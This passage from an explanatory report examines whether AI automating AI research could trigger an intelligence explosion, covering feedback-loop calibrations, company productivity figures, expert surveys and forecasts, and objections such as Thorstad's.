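Investment can strengthen the loop long before robots build factories. Cunningham and colleagues apply Davidson and colleagues' model of economic feedback to a single company, whose better AI brings in revenue that buys more chips and data. Part of this loop needs no research, because training the next model on more computers makes it more capable. In their simplified version, the strengths of the research loop and the money loops add up, and growth accelerates if the total exceeds 1. If the research loop had a strength of 0.6, growth would accelerate once the money loops added more than 0.4.

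It is hard to say how much of today's investment in AI is feedback. AI companies fund most of their expansion with money from investors, not revenue. This money is part of the loop if investors provide it because the last model was better than expected, but it is an outside input if they would have provided it anyway. Either way, spending on AI cannot keep growing much faster than the economy that pays for it.

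### How strong is the loop today?

The estimates of r describe what would happen once AI did all the research. Cunningham and colleagues estimated how strong the research loop is now, while people still do much of the work. They multiplied three factors:

- the returns to research, r
- the extra research effort that comes from more capable AI
- the extra capability that comes from more efficient algorithms

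If the product is above 1, each improvement leads to more than enough research to produce the next one, and progress accelerates without further outside inputs.

Cunningham and colleagues set r at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both roughly tripled each year. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, Epoch AI's combined score from many benchmarks. Across past models, the score rises by about 4.5 points each time training computation doubles, and they assume that doubling efficiency has the same effect. Converted from doublings to continuous growth, this makes the third factor 6.5. The product then exceeds 1 only if each extra point on the index raises research productivity by more than about 15% (1/6.5). For example, Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so the switch would have had to raise Anthropic's research productivity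 by more than about 15% for the product to exceed 1.

The only evidence on the actual gain is rough. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 members of its research teams how much more they produced with Claude Mythos Preview than they would without AI. The median answer was about four times as much. Cunningham and colleagues assumed that AI provided no gain in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out, and noted that Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than that model. A fourfold gain spread over 16 points is about 9% per point. The product of the three factors is then about 0.56, well below 1.

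The 9% figure seems too high. Anthropic expects that the true gain in March was somewhat lower than its staff estimated, and the staff were judging their own output. Research also needs computers, not just people. If labour makes up a third of research inputs and the inputs combine in proportion to their costs, a fourfold gain in labour raises research effort by only 59%, or about 3% per point.

But the average over 16 points may hide a recent rise. Early language models hardly helped with research, and Cunningham and colleagues think that each further point now brings a larger gain. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last eight of the 16 points, the recent figure would be about 17% a point, above the threshold. The threshold is just as uncertain. If efficiency has really grown tenfold a year while effort tripled, r is 2.1 and the threshold falls to about 7%.

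A second estimate of the same factor uses what laboratories spend on running AI. Cunningham and colleagues infer from older studies of the trade-off between better models and more computation per answer that one extra point on the index is equivalent to running about 15–30% more AI researchers. The gain in total research effort is that percentage multiplied by the share of research spending that goes on running AI. Even at 30%, the share would have to be about half for the gain to reach 15% a point. Nobody outside the laboratories knows the share, but it is rising. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the part of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months.

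In a note for METR, two of the researchers call the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They also say there isn't overwhelming evidence for any of the possible bottlenecks, so they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The estimate of 0.56 is best read as a reason to doubt that AI progress was sustaining its own acceleration by early 2026.

### A calibration based on automated tasks

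Tadepalli published a different calibration in October 2026, based on how quickly AI is taking over research tasks. In his model, efficiency determines how much AI labour a fixed stock of computers supplies, and capability determines the share of tasks that AI can do. If only efficiency improves, the tasks left to people hold back the whole project. If only capability improves, the same amount of AI labour is spread across more tasks. Runaway growth therefore requires the returns to both to exceed 1.

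He measured efficiency mainly by the fall in the computation needed to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science questions. Combined with estimates from training, this gave efficiency growth of about 2.5 times a year, slightly faster than the growth in laboratory staff. The resulting return is 1.07, with a 95% range of 0.45 to 2.52.

To measure capability, Tadepalli used METR's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that a model completes with a 50% success rate. The horizon has doubled every 131 days since 2023. He attributed 46% of this growth to software and the rest to larger training runs. He then used the time people took on METR's 96 test tasks to calculate that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still needs people. This gave a return of 3.45, with a range of 0.60 to 8.22.

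Tadepalli drew 200,000 random sets of values to combine the uncertainties. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of them. He warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion, because it depends on the ranges he chose for the inputs. The more robust result is that efficiency was the weaker of the two returns in 80% of the draws. None of the draws produced runaway growth when efficiency growth was in its slowest fifth, but 85% did when it was in its fastest fifth.

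The model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training, so it cannot help with the dispute that Whitfill and Wu tried to resolve. The capability figure also depends on the assumption that METR's tasks have the same spread of lengths as the work inside a laboratory. But METR's suite consists of tasks that a person can finish and a program can score, which excludes work such as setting research priorities for a year.

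### Company figures and measured progress

AI companies have better access to the relevant data than anyone else, but outsiders can rarely check what they publish. The table separates the companies' own figures from measurements by other organisations.

| Measure | Figure | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Share of Anthropic's new code written by Claude | Low single digits before February 2025, over 80% in May 2026 | Self-reported |
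| Code added per Anthropic engineer per day | 8 times the 2024 level by the second quarter of 2026 | Self-reported |
| Claude's success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended coding tasks | 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months | Self-reported, judged by Claude |
| Anthropic's AI research and development led by Claude | Under 1% in February 2026, 26% in August | Self-reported, rated by Anthropic's models |
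| Effect of AI on technical workers' output | 1.4 to 2 times | Workers' own estimates, collected by METR |
| Time horizon of leading models | Doubled every 196 days over 2019–2025, every 131 days since 2023 | Measured by METR |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Up 14 to 16 points a year since 2024 | Calculated by Epoch AI |

The code figures are the weakest measure of research progress. Anthropic says an eightfold rise in lines of code almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. Some of the extra code does work that people would otherwise have left undone. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that this would have taken a person four years, but no one would have spent that long on it, so the project did not bring the next model forward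 by that much.

Anthropic expects human review to become the bottleneck if people can't check code as fast as Claude writes it. It already uses an automated reviewer, which it calculates would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website. People also still choose most of the goals. Anthropic argues that this need not prevent a large speed-up, since most progress comes from scaling something up, finding what breaks and fixing it, while ideas as important as the transformer arrive years apart. However, if Gundlach and colleagues are right that the transformer accounts for most of the measured gain in efficiency, those ideas matter more than one would expect from how rarely they arrive.

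Anthropic's measure of the work that Claude leads is closer to what models of the feedback loop require. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* explains that the company divided its research and development into 378 kinds of task, weighted each by staff time, and rated how far AI had automated it. Anthropic published only the totals, so Tadepalli could not use the individual ratings in his calibration.

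Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, a September 2026 document on the model's abilities and risks, found no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI, even though the share of work that Claude leads had risen from under 1% to 26% in six months. The two findings are compatible. If the work that Claude leads took no time at all and nothing else became faster, the overall pace would increase by only 35%. Claude also helps with much of the rest, but that help would have to save a lot of time to double the overall pace.

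The outside measurements are mixed. METR's time horizon has grown faster since 2023 than over the whole period since 2019. Feedback can't explain much of the early acceleration, because AI contributed little to AI research before 2025. Whitfill and Wu, for instance, treated its contribution up to 2023 as zero and called 2024 borderline. Larger training runs and new training methods are more likely causes.

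The Epoch index has risen at a fairly steady rate since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues' figures imply a rise of roughly 16 to 18 points a year if the feedback does not strengthen, which is slightly more than the index has gained. A tripling of efficiency each year adds about 7 points, and a four- to fivefold growth in training computation adds 9 to 10. More than half of the expected rise comes from larger training runs, which investors have largely paid for.

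In *Where's the "Intelligence Explosion"?* (September 2026), Ramez Naam also interpreted OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat, even though the company's models had improved on many other tests. This is evidence against a strong feedback loop so far, if those tasks resemble the work that limits progress.

If AI had doubled the pace of software progress, the index should eventually rise by about 7 more points a year, which would be easy to see. But the gain would take months to show because outsiders can measure it only in a new model. Claude led a much smaller share of Anthropic's work before the summer, and the September 2026 index mostly reflects research from that earlier period.

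## Expert forecasts and the arguments behind them

Estimates of r for software lie on both sides of 1, so forecasting the effect of automated AI research takes a lot of judgement. Most expert surveys ask when AI will reach some level of ability, and very few ask how fast progress would be after that.

### What AI researchers expect

One exception is AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). AI Impacts wrote to authors from six leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, or 15% of those it reached. Three groups, each of about 300 respondents, answered different questions about an intelligence explosion.

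One group read a short argument that if AI systems do nearly all research and development, improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. According to the argument, this feedback could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years. The group then rated how likely the argument was to be broadly correct.

| Answer | Share of 299 respondents |
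|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 9% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 20% |
| About even (41–60%) | 24% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 23% |

The Future of Life Institute's *Are we close to an intelligence explosion?* summarises this as 53% of respondents thinking an explosion at least 50% likely. That figure includes everyone in the middle band, some of whom may have had 45% in mind, so the true share is between 29% and 53%. The argument is also conditional, so a respondent could accept it and still doubt that AI will ever do nearly all research.

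The other two groups had to assume that high-level machine intelligence exists, meaning that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people. One group's median answer was a 20% chance that global technological progress would then speed up dramatically, for example tenfold, within two years, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. The other group put the chance that there would be machines vastly better than people at all professions at 10% within two years and 60% within thirty.

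These answers don't measure belief in runaway growth, because cheap AI workers could make research ten times as fast through a one-time expansion of the workforce, and the pace might then stay constant.

AI Impacts ran its next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the researchers' combined forecast gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, compared with 2047 in the 2023 survey and 2061 in 2016. Someone can bring the date forward by five years without changing their mind about what happens next, so an earlier date doesn't imply a faster explosion. The answers were also nearly two years old by the time they appeared. When the researchers gave them, Claude was writing only a few per cent of Anthropic's new code.

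The Forecasting Research Institute has more recent forecasts from its LEAP panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists, policy researchers and forecasters with strong records. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) covers the spring 2026 round, in which the median expert expected artificial general intelligence in 2050 if it arrives this century. The definition required AI to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation.

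The institute has also said that recent benchmark results suggest the median expert is substantially underestimating progress. This is a good reason to make the forecast dates earlier, but a weaker reason to expect an explosion, because benchmark scores also rise when companies pay for larger training runs.

The panel came closer to the question of explosive progress when it considered a "rapid" scenario for 2030, in which AI compresses years of research into days or weeks. The institute first reported that the average expert gave this scenario a 23% chance, but it changed the wording after criticism, according to *Introducing LEAP*. The experts had predicted what share of the panel would say in 2030 that the world most resembled the rapid scenario, and their average prediction was 23%. An expert could give that answer either because they saw a 23% chance of a world that the whole panel would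 call rapid, or because they were certain of a mixed outcome that 23% of the panel would call rapid.

### Dates for automation

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts when an "automated coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for programming. The group's *AI Futures Model* (2025) put the full automation of coding three to five years later than its previous model, largely because the group expected AI to speed up research less before coding was fully automated. Three months later, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date from late 2029 to mid-2028. The *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) reported slightly shorter timelines and somewhat more confidence in them. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a further update from November 2026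 titled "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

Changing a forecast as evidence arrives is sensible, and the group had said it would update in both directions. But changes of a year or more within a few months suggest that the central date is only a rough guide.

In May 2026, The Decoder reported that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, put the chance of an AI system building its own successor with no human involvement at about 30% by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028. Like the automated coder, this is a forecast about automation. It could come true without speeding up progress if the successor took as much time and computing power to build as a human-built one.

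In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives a 50% chance that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034, but he calls the speed of self-improvement "one of the biggest blank spots in my model". He argues that nobody knows what happens when a laboratory has far more talent than computers, and that progress could "fizzle out completely" or "go vertical".

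### A tenfold acceleration in 17 months

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) defines an intelligence explosion as AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of progress into months or less. Its 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of neural networks, as well as Clark and OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki.

Chan and colleagues first estimate the size of the AI workforce. OpenAI's computers can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day. In one set of AI research tasks, models used about 500,000 tokens on work that takes a person up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, and they allow for an error of a factor of ten either way. The estimate assumes that AI systems as good as expert researchers would need no more computing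 power to run than today's models.

They then use values of 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β in Jones's equation. These are the averages of Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates for three fields of AI research. With these values, once AI does all the research, each doubling of software quality takes 76% as long as the one before. If the first takes four and a half months, the pace reaches ten times today's after about 17 months, and a year's progress at the present rate would then take about five weeks.

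A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high because it means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast. Jones's model allows at most twice as fast, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The table keeps r at 1.39 and lowers λ.

| λ | β | Months until progress is ten times as fast |
|---|---|---|
| 1.40 | 1.01 | 17 |
| 1.0 | 0.72 | 23 |
| 0.6 | 0.43 | 37 |

The acceleration still happens, but it takes up to twice as long. It disappears if r is below 1, and the 90% intervals for two of the three fields extend well below 1. Chan and colleagues also think the growth of computing power may have inflated the estimates of r, and the calculation leaves out possible shortages of computers or data. The calculation is conservative in one respect, because it starts from today's pace even though millions of extra researchers would probably raise that pace at once.

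The first 17 months might look less dramatic than the term "intelligence explosion" suggests. Software quality would double about 8.5 times. If each doubling added 4.5 points to the Epoch Capabilities Index, as Cunningham and colleagues assume for efficiency, the index would rise by about 38 points, roughly what it has recently gained every two and a half years. Recent gains came partly from larger training runs, which this calculation excludes. Yet if the same formula still held, software quality would become infinite two months later. Chan and colleagues reject that result because some problems have to be solved in sequence and hardware speed is limited. They add that economists have tested such equations only on growth of a few per cent a year.

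Their date for automation also depends on which trend they extrapolate. They use METR's time horizon, which they say has doubled about every three months since 2024, and project that AI will be able to do months-long AI research projects by mid-2028. If AI could do one-day tasks in September 2026, that rate would bring it to six-month tasks by mid-2028. The slower rate METR measured since 2023, a doubling every 131 days, would bring it to tasks of about six weeks.

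Chan and colleagues conclude that an explosion is consistent with the evidence, not that one is likely. Their paper relies on the same work by Cunningham, Davidson, Whitfill and others, so it does not independently support the estimates of the feedback loop.

### Thorstad's objections

The philosopher Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, argues against a more extreme claim. He defines the singularity hypothesis as the view that the general intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until they are orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He accepts for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but he objects to growth like that in a model by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, where intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, rises a thousandfold within 17.9 months and goes to infinity at 18.

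Thorstad considers runaway growth so implausible at the outset that its supporters need very strong evidence. He argues that ideas get harder to find, comparing research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. For instance, a billion dollars of research produced more than forty approved drugs in the 1950s but less than one by the 2000s. He thinks replacing human researchers with AI would not solve this, because the difficulty lies in the problems themselves.

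Thorstad also cites the 18-fold fall in research productivity for computer chips, but the same data put r at about 5, well above the threshold for runaway growth. His examples show that problems get harder, but not that their difficulty grows faster than research capacity.

His points about bottlenecks and physical limits are stronger. Any step of an algorithm that can't be sped up limits how much faster the whole algorithm can run, as in Amdahl's law. Chip-makers face overheating, factories that cost billions and transistors only about ten times as wide as an atom. These limits make growth over many orders of magnitude doubtful, but they leave room for a shorter burst. A tenfold acceleration that then stopped would satisfy the AI Impacts question but fall far short of the hypothesis Thorstad disputes, so he could be right without Chan and colleagues being wrong.

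Thorstad also objects that intelligence grows much more slowly than the resources behind it. The computing power applied to chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil-reservoir models grew exponentially, while performance improved at best linearly. Leading chips had 33 million times as many transistors in 2022 as in 1972, and he doubts that computers became 33 million times as intelligent. This argument depends on the choice of scale, as Elo ratings show, but it gives reason to doubt that a hundredfold gain in efficiency makes an AI a hundred times as good at research.

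Thorstad is most persuasive when he answers the arguments for runaway growth. The philosopher David Chalmers claimed that greater intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. His evidence was Alan Turing, who was only slightly better at design than an average person, yet whose advantage led to the computer. Thorstad answers that one case from the start of computing, when easy discoveries were still available, doesn't show what happens after many rounds of improvement. Bostrom described several ways in which AI might stay easy to improve, such as simplifying a simulated brain so that it runs faster. Thorstad finds some of them plausible but sees no reason to expect the gains to last. The same criticism applies to estimates of r, which cover only the levels of technology that researchers have already reached.

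The AI researcher Nathan Lambert took a milder position in 2026, which he called "lossy self-improvement". He argued that AI does help to build better AI, but friction uses up part of the gain each time. Whether progress still accelerates depends on the strength of the feedback loop as well as the size of the losses. In Burtsev's model, a laboratory with an r of 1.2 stops accelerating if it loses more than a sixth of each gain, but one with an r of 1.9 could lose nearly half and keep accelerating.

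### One project or the whole economy

Yudkowsky and Hanson debated in 2008 whether a single AI project could leave everyone else behind. Yudkowsky thought it could, because a few deep insights into how minds work might be enough. He argued that human brains are not very different in design from chimpanzee brains, yet humans took over the planet. Hanson replied that people owe that success largely to culture, which lets them copy and accumulate each other's discoveries. He expected AI to improve through many small contributions that firms buy or copy from one another, so that the economy would accelerate more or less together.

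The history of language models partly supports both Yudkowsky and Hanson. One design, the transformer, accounts for most of the efficiency gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, which fits Yudkowsky's emphasis on insight. But Google's researchers published the design and their competitors adopted it, as Hanson would have predicted. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate from May 2026 that openly available models were only four months behind the best closed ones.

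The lag may not stay short. If the leader became ten times as fast and the others did not, a four-month lag would amount to more than three years of progress at today's pace. Secrecy could also slow the copying. AI Impacts believes that its latest survey underrepresents researchers from the leading companies because these companies publish less and less at the conferences it draws on.

### Measurable quantities and historical comparisons

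Much of this disagreement is about measurable quantities, including r, the loss in each round and the lag between laboratories. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) similarly describes the central uncertainty as how much AI can contribute to progress and how far the increasing resources needed for progress offset AI's contribution.

Other disagreements come from the choice of historical comparison. CSET's *When AI Builds AI* contrasts observers who see the start of Good's feedback loop with others who think AI tools are more like spreadsheets replacing paper. Both groups can explain the same productivity figures while people still direct the research.

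Thorstad's demand for extraordinary evidence also depends on the period used for comparison. Sustained acceleration looks extraordinary next to a century of steady growth in income per person, but less so next to the ten thousand years before it. He uses the slowdown in world population growth as a warning, but we can't infer from population figures whether AI research will meet an equivalent of the fall in birth rates.

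### What surveys can show

Surveys record researchers' disagreements well, and the 2023 answers make it hard to call an explosion either a fringe idea or the consensus. Surveys are much less reliable as forecasts. In the same survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task by 2047, but a 50% chance that they could do every occupation only by 2116. A machine that can do every task should be able to do every job, so the 69-year gap must be largely due to the wording. Two of the three explosion questions told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence, and the gap suggests they had no settled idea of what that meant.

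Forecasts also depend on who is asked. *The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026) found that 91% of Anthropic's staff expected AI to be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of American adults. The staff know more about the technology, but optimists are also more likely to join an AI company, and the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap is due to each.

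Long-range forecasts of AI have a poor record, with some predicting advances too early and others too late. Good wrote in 1965 that an ultraintelligent machine would more likely than not exist by the end of the twentieth century. Respondents to more recent surveys seem to have expected some advances too late. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), the paper on the 2023 survey, reports at least even odds that by 2028 AI could download and fine-tune a language model by itself, and by early 2026 agents were already improving the code that trains such models. Forecasters can check predictions like these within a few years, but forecasts of an intelligence explosion have not yet been tested, so there is no record to show whose judgement on it deserves the most weight.
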